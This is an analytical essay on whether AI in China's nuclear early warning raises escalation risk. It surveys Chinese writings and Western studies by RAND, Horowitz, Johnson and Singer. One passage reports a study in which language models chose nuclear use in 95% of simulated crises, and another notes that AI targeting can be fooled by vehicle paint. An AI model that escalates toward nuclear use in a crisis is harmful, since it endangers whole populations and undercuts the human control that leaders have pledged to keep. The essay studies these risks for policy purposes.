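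Their article is also not fully independent support for Saalman, since it cites her 904-text survey as evidence of Chinese priorities. But it explains more precisely how AI could contribute to a false alarm. That explanation supports the premise about escalation better than ambiguous warheads or drone collisions do, because the software would sit directly between the sensors and the people deciding whether to retaliate.

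### Chinese warnings about false alarms

Richter and Tom think that China is unlikely to automate retaliation itself. In 2021 an expert writing in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to warn against doing so. President Xi Jinping has also affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The article is only one expert's view, but it is stronger evidence against Saalman's argument than a paper in an engineering journal would be, because it deals directly with nuclear retaliation and appeared in the military's newspaper.

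Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel at Tsinghua University, argued in 2024 that false alarms become more likely when all the major powers raise the readiness of their nuclear forces. He was writing about President Biden's nuclear posture, but Richter and Tom read the argument as an indirect criticism of China's own early warning counterstrike. If they are right, at least one former officer saw the danger in the policy that Saalman expected China's fear of missing an attack to encourage.

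The Chinese studies on suppressing false alarms in infrared satellites show that engineers also take the problem seriously. Richter and Tom observe that these researchers propose technical fixes and rarely suggest political safeguards, which might slow a response. That description is fair, but engineers would be expected to propose engineering solutions, so the studies are weak evidence of what officers or political leaders would accept.

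Some Chinese analysts want AI in early warning for almost the opposite reason to the one Saalman gave. They believe it could improve the data, distinguish real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. In 2022 Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued that more reliable detection would reduce misjudgement, and that AI could make arms control agreements easier to enforce. He also argued that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving autonomous platforms for delivering nuclear weapons, a claim many arms controllers would find alarming.

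China could therefore put AI into its warning system because it fears false alarms, missed attacks, or both. This weakens Saalman's explanation but not her prediction. The reason still affects the risk, since engineers would tune the same software differently depending on which error they wanted to reduce.

According to Saalman's summary of their 2018 Tsinghua report, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng thought that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when nuclear powers do not trust each other. They wrote that the instability caused by AI was "not completely unsolvable" at the technical level, and saw a use for AI in verifying disarmament. But they feared that an arms race could push countries into deploying unsafe AI, and that leaders might have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

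Other Chinese writers distrust AI itself. Lu Chuanying, a former head of a Chinese research centre on cyberspace governance, warned in 2025 that opaque AI in facilities such as nuclear control systems could make people doubt its decisions in an emergency. Saalman points out that Chinese academic work on these subjects draws on Western writing, especially American. Chinese authors may therefore be repeating American worries when they warn about false alarms or about losing the ability to launch a second strike, which makes it harder to draw a sharp contrast between Chinese and American fears.

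### The fear of being found

In November 2026 Chris Buckley, chief China correspondent of *The New York Times*, reported on more than 100 recent Chinese studies, the latest large review of Chinese writing. According to Stanciuc, Buckley found that military researchers had a different fear, that American AI would make China's nuclear missiles easier to detect, track and destroy. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing expects AI to make it much harder for the missiles to survive.

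Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut the time the United States takes to make a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Missiles would fly no faster, so Chinese radars and satellites would have as much time as before to detect them. Faster decisions would matter more for a mobile launcher that the United States had already found.

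Suppose the launcher can drive at 40 km an hour in any direction and an American missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If the United States also needs 30 minutes to decide, the launcher has an hour to move and could be anywhere within 40 km. If the decision takes 90 seconds, the launcher could be anywhere within 21 km, an area 28% as large. A real launcher mostly has to follow roads, which could make the attacker's task easier still.

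The *Times* review strongly supports the premise that American technology makes Chinese experts doubt their deterrent, but it offers little support for the claim that they worry mainly about missing an attack. Stanciuc also reports that China is testing AI to help its own missiles evade defences, which, like the glider research, would not help China detect an incoming attack.

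## Where the argument stands among accounts of AI and nuclear stability

The fear that AI will find hidden missiles has its own literature. On 24 April 2018, the day Saalman's article appeared, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, announced one of the main works in this literature, a paper based on three workshops with experts in AI and nuclear security. According to the announcement, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), the danger is that AI will encourage people to take "potentially apocalyptic risks", while AI-controlled doomsday machines are unlikely.

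### Missiles that an enemy can track

Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, describe escalation that starts when a state comes to believe an adversary can track its mobile launchers. Even if the tracking does not work, the state may fire its missiles before it loses them. The World Economic Forum (2018) quoted Geist as saying that people who expect to lose by hesitating could get "itchier trigger fingers".

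In a RAND model, an attacker whose missiles take ten minutes to arrive would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones to cover everywhere one launcher could have gone. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could do the same, and even conventional weapons might be enough if fired from a few minutes away. The attacker would therefore need forces close to the launchers, and seeing them gather could persuade the defender to fire. Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep such weapons a certain distance away.

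Deception might also help. One workshop group, which included an expert on networks that generate convincing fakes, thought states could mislead any AI used to find their launchers. In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, their 2018 summary for the *Bulletin*, Lohn and Geist mention that the way a vehicle is painted can mislead an AI.

The two researchers also hope that AI will make early warning more reliable, so that officials are less likely to retaliate after a false alarm. But Saalman expects the wish for better warning to add to the danger. Both could be right, depending on whether engineers use the improvement to reduce false alarms or missed attacks.

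### Why insecure states might automate

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, propose that the more a state doubts it could retaliate after a first strike, the more attractive risky automation becomes. Saalman's claim about China would be one case of this general rule. A state with secure forces can tolerate missing an attack because it can still retaliate afterwards. In their account, escalation starts when operators believe an automated system that is wrong. In 2003, American crews operating Patriot air defences shot down two friendly aircraft, although humans made the final decision to fire. Forces that could survive an attack would reduce the temptation to automate, and good design and training would make the remaining automation safer.

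A simple calculation shows what the rule implies. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *M* the harm from ignoring a real attack and *F* the harm from responding to a false alarm. Responding is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or in other words when

p > F / (F + M)

The values below are invented, for a case where the response is to send launchers out of their bases. *F* would be far higher if the response were an actual launch.

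| State | M | F | Responds when the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure forces | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Insecure forces | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Secure forces, less concern about false alarms | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| Insecure forces, less concern about false alarms | 90 | 30 | 25% |

The rule Horowitz and colleagues propose concerns *M*, which falls as more of a country's missiles can survive an attack. Saalman's contrast between Chinese and American writers may also concern *F*, since experts who think less about false alarms may underrate the harm those alarms do. A larger or better-hidden arsenal would lower *M* but leave *F* unchanged. If Saalman is right about both, China could build a secure force and still respond to weaker alarms than the United States would.

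Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, lists China with North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps Russia as states that are less confident that they could retaliate and so more inclined to automate. He also gives a reason China might underrate *F*. He writes that Chinese strategists are highly confident that the no-first-use pledge will keep a conventional war from turning nuclear, so China's leaders may overlook how a misunderstanding could escalate.

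In Johnson's account, escalation starts in a conventional war that AI has made too fast for commanders to follow. The United States would have a strong incentive to attack China's mobile missiles and their command systems, and Beijing could take such an attack for the start of a disarming strike. Johnson wants the great powers to prevent this escalation by agreeing on rules and transparency for military AI. He doubts that better intelligence alone would calm them, because both sides would need to trust it and have equal access to it.

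Both works cite Saalman's article on what China fears, so neither is independent evidence for the claim. Both also state it more strongly than her evidence allows. She inferred the fear mainly from technical writing, but Horowitz and colleagues attribute it to Chinese officials, and Johnson attributes it to Beijing.

### How trust in AI changes over time

Michael Horowitz returned to the subject after two years as a senior official in the US Department of Defense. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that states more confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to integrate AI in ways that raise the risk of rapid escalation. He presents this as a theoretical prediction because there is still too little evidence to measure AI's effect on nuclear stability.

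In his account, escalation could start in several ways. A warning system trained on simulated attacks might make a mistake that its operators trust, or a military might trust the system so much that it removes the operators. Fast conventional warfare might make leaders fear losing before they can decide anything, so they might adopt launch on warning or authorize field commanders in advance to fire.

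Horowitz also takes the opposite case seriously. Militaries test weapons to make sure they work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) includes fewer missed attacks among the arguments for automation, because an unseen attack is more likely to succeed.

He also doubts that AI will soon make mobile missiles easy to destroy. An attacker would have to track all of them at once, pass on their positions and hit them before they moved. If an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all would be 0.6%. At 99% it would be 37%, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city. An attacker who made this calculation would probably hold back, though the defender might not trust the attacker to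 do so.

To reconcile the two sets of arguments, Horowitz adds time. He expects trust in a new technology to pass through three stages. At first people trust it more than it deserves. After some failures they trust it too little, as Union generals did in the American Civil War when they preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loaders that already worked well. With experience, trust comes to match performance. The early stage is the most dangerous, because an officer on Petrov's shift would then be most likely to believe a mistaken machine. Later, officers might ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. (Horowitz calls this kind of undue distrust a "false negative", which has nothing to do with missing an attack.)

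Saalman's argument fits into this account as the case of one insecure state, and each strengthens the other. A state that fears for its deterrent has a reason to buy AI early, when people are most likely to trust it too much. But that fear doesn't determine what the state will buy. It could use AI to detect attacks, or it could use AI to hide launchers or protect communications, with much less risk of starting a war by mistake. Saalman's claim that China fears missing an attack is more specific, because it predicts investment in detection and a preference for sensitive settings on detection systems.

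Horowitz names Russia, North Korea and Pakistan as states that might find automation tempting, but not China. But he offers a motive for China to automate that does not depend on having a weak deterrent. He argues that autocratic rulers often distrust their own soldiers and may want machines to replace people who could disobey. He thinks Leninist states such as China are especially likely to centralise control in this way.

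China's buildup may help separate these explanations. If China's doubts about its ability to retaliate drive risky uses of AI, its interest in those uses should fade as its forces become harder to destroy. If the interest persists, better explanations would be distrust of its own officers and fear of being left behind in AI, which SIPRI thinks may also lead states to automate. The test is imperfect because many of the new missiles are in silos and depend on warning of an attack.

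Horowitz recommends training as well as secure forces. He and Lauren Kahn found earlier that people with little knowledge or experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it. Teaching warning officers where the software fails would reduce the danger even in a state that still feared a disarming strike.

### People who start the war themselves

Peter W. Singer, an American writer on war and technology, argues that much of this debate is about the wrong danger. His essay for AI Frontiers, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), responds to a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Singer thinks no government will let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. His reasons are that enemies could manipulate the system's inputs, there is no nuclear war to train it on, US law calls for a human in the loop,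 and, most importantly, political leaders will not give up the most important decision of their lives.

Singer also sees little military demand for AI in nuclear roles. Armies want AI to find and hit moving targets repeatedly, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have already chosen. He cites a study of more than 9,000 PLA requests for AI proposals, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

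These are good reasons to doubt that China will automate a launch order. They are much weaker objections to Saalman's argument, because she expected AI mainly in early warning and other supporting roles. A leader who insists on deciding alone still needs people or machines to determine whether missiles are coming.

Singer and Horowitz could both be right about autocrats, even though they seem to disagree. Singer expects autocrats to delegate even less than elected leaders do, but a ruler could keep the launch order for himself and still replace the officers below him with machines. There would then be no officer like Petrov to question the alarm.

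In Singer's account, people start a nuclear war, and AI makes this more likely by intensifying arms races, spreading false information and shortening the time leaders have to decide. His main example of lost time is the hypersonic glider. AI-assisted navigation helps it fly around sensors, so leaders may have less than ten minutes to respond instead of 15 to 30. People under such pressure tend to settle on the first idea someone proposes. Singer recommends limiting these weapons, improving defences and educating leaders better about AI.

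This is close to Saalman's starting point, since Chinese authors feared gliders for the same reason. But Singer worries about a leader deciding badly in a crisis, whichever error that leader fears more, while Saalman worries about what planners build years earlier to keep the leader from being surprised.

### Scenarios in which the sides fear different errors

Saalman's main addition to these accounts is that a country's fears determine which error its engineers try hardest to avoid. Horowitz and colleagues and Johnson both describe a Soviet precedent. The KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength so that leaders would know when they had to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply reports that matched the leadership's view that the United States wanted first-strike superiority, and the program's results, which drew on those reports,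 then reinforced the leaders' fear.

During a NATO exercise in 1983, Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of its forces because it feared the exercise might be cover for an attack. The Soviet Union had an enormous arsenal, so countries with large arsenals can have this fear too.

Scenario and wargame designers should therefore specify what each side fears as well as what weapons it has. In one scenario at RAND's first workshop, China gradually caught up with the United States and Russia in nuclear weapons. Participants filled in technical details such as each side's surveillance and command systems and the number and capabilities of its missiles. Those details matter, but they do not determine how a government will react to a doubtful alarm.

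With the invented thresholds in the table, a secure state would wait after an alarm that had a 70% chance of being real, while an insecure one would send out its launchers. The other side's satellites would then detect missiles leaving their bases, which might look like preparation for an attack. A game in which both sides have the 90% threshold would never reach this step, and its designers might conclude that the crisis was stable. If Saalman is wrong about China, a game based on her claim would exaggerate the danger instead. The safest course is to play the game under both assumptions and compare the outcomes.

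The 2018 Beijing workshop was better suited to finding such differences because SIPRI and a Chinese research institute brought together experts from China, Japan, South Korea, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. In two sessions, small groups built scenarios to examine how military AI might threaten stability and how to reduce the risk.

In the volume that followed, Saalman argued that national assumptions drive decisions and would probably also form the basis of military algorithms. One of her examples was the American belief that Russia would escalate a conflict to end it, which seems to have contributed to US support for low-yield nuclear weapons in 2018. Another was China's interest in swarms of unmanned vehicles, which suggested a fear of losing command systems to precise American weapons. Either assumption could remain built into an algorithm as fact long after the people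 who held it had changed their minds.

### Remedies and the fear of a missed attack

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz sees this as a sign that both countries want to avoid an accidental war. Singer thinks they agreed so easily because neither would ever have considered the alternative. In either case, the pledge does little to ease China's fear of missing an attack, because it covers only who gives the order to launch and does not help China detect an attack or survive one.

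The pledge also leaves room for AI in early warning. China's November 2025 white paper called for better early warning and rapid response, and AI could assist with both while Xi kept the final decision. The United States used broader language in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions ..." on nuclear weapons. "Informing" seems to cover early warning, but AI could still analyse the data as long as a person took part.

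A stricter rule might make the fear worse. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed its leaders, though accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Officers would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. Horowitz and colleagues report that it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders themselves. If they knew retaliation was certain, they had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

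A ban on such systems would remove one dangerous route to war, but also one way for states to cope with the risk of missing an attack. Horowitz therefore expects states with insecure forces to be the least willing to sign. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, stresses that an agreement restricting AI would also be hard to verify, and recommends that states limit themselves as well. He adds that the risk of any use of AI depends on a country's wider nuclear posture. The same warning software would be far more dangerous in a state that planned to launch on warning than in one that planned to wait.

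Horowitz also proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vehicles, modelled on a Cold War agreement between the American and Soviet navies. In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone and returned it after days of diplomatic argument. Rules for such incidents could make a collision less likely to escalate, but they would not reduce China's fear of a surprise attack on its missiles.

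Limits on the weapons themselves would address the fear more directly. Fewer gliders would mean fewer weapons that radars detect late, and keeping American missiles farther from China would give its launchers more time to move. Both limits would be hard to negotiate. China would have to limit its own gliders in return, and the United States keeps forces in the region partly to reassure its allies, though Geist and Lohn point out that such forces can also alarm an adversary.

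China could take other steps without anyone's agreement. Horowitz and colleagues suggest making nuclear communications more resilient with uncrewed aircraft that stay aloft for long periods and could relay orders if an attack destroyed satellites. If commanders could still receive orders after an attack, failing to detect it in its first minutes would matter less.

The same paper proposes that warning screens show what the sensors have measured. In 1983 Petrov's screen reported a missile strike when the satellite had detected only a flash. A screen that reported a flash would have been just as sensitive to a real attack, and it would have made clear that a strike was uncertain. But the officer would have to work out what the flash meant, and a government that fears responding too late may not want to allow time for that.
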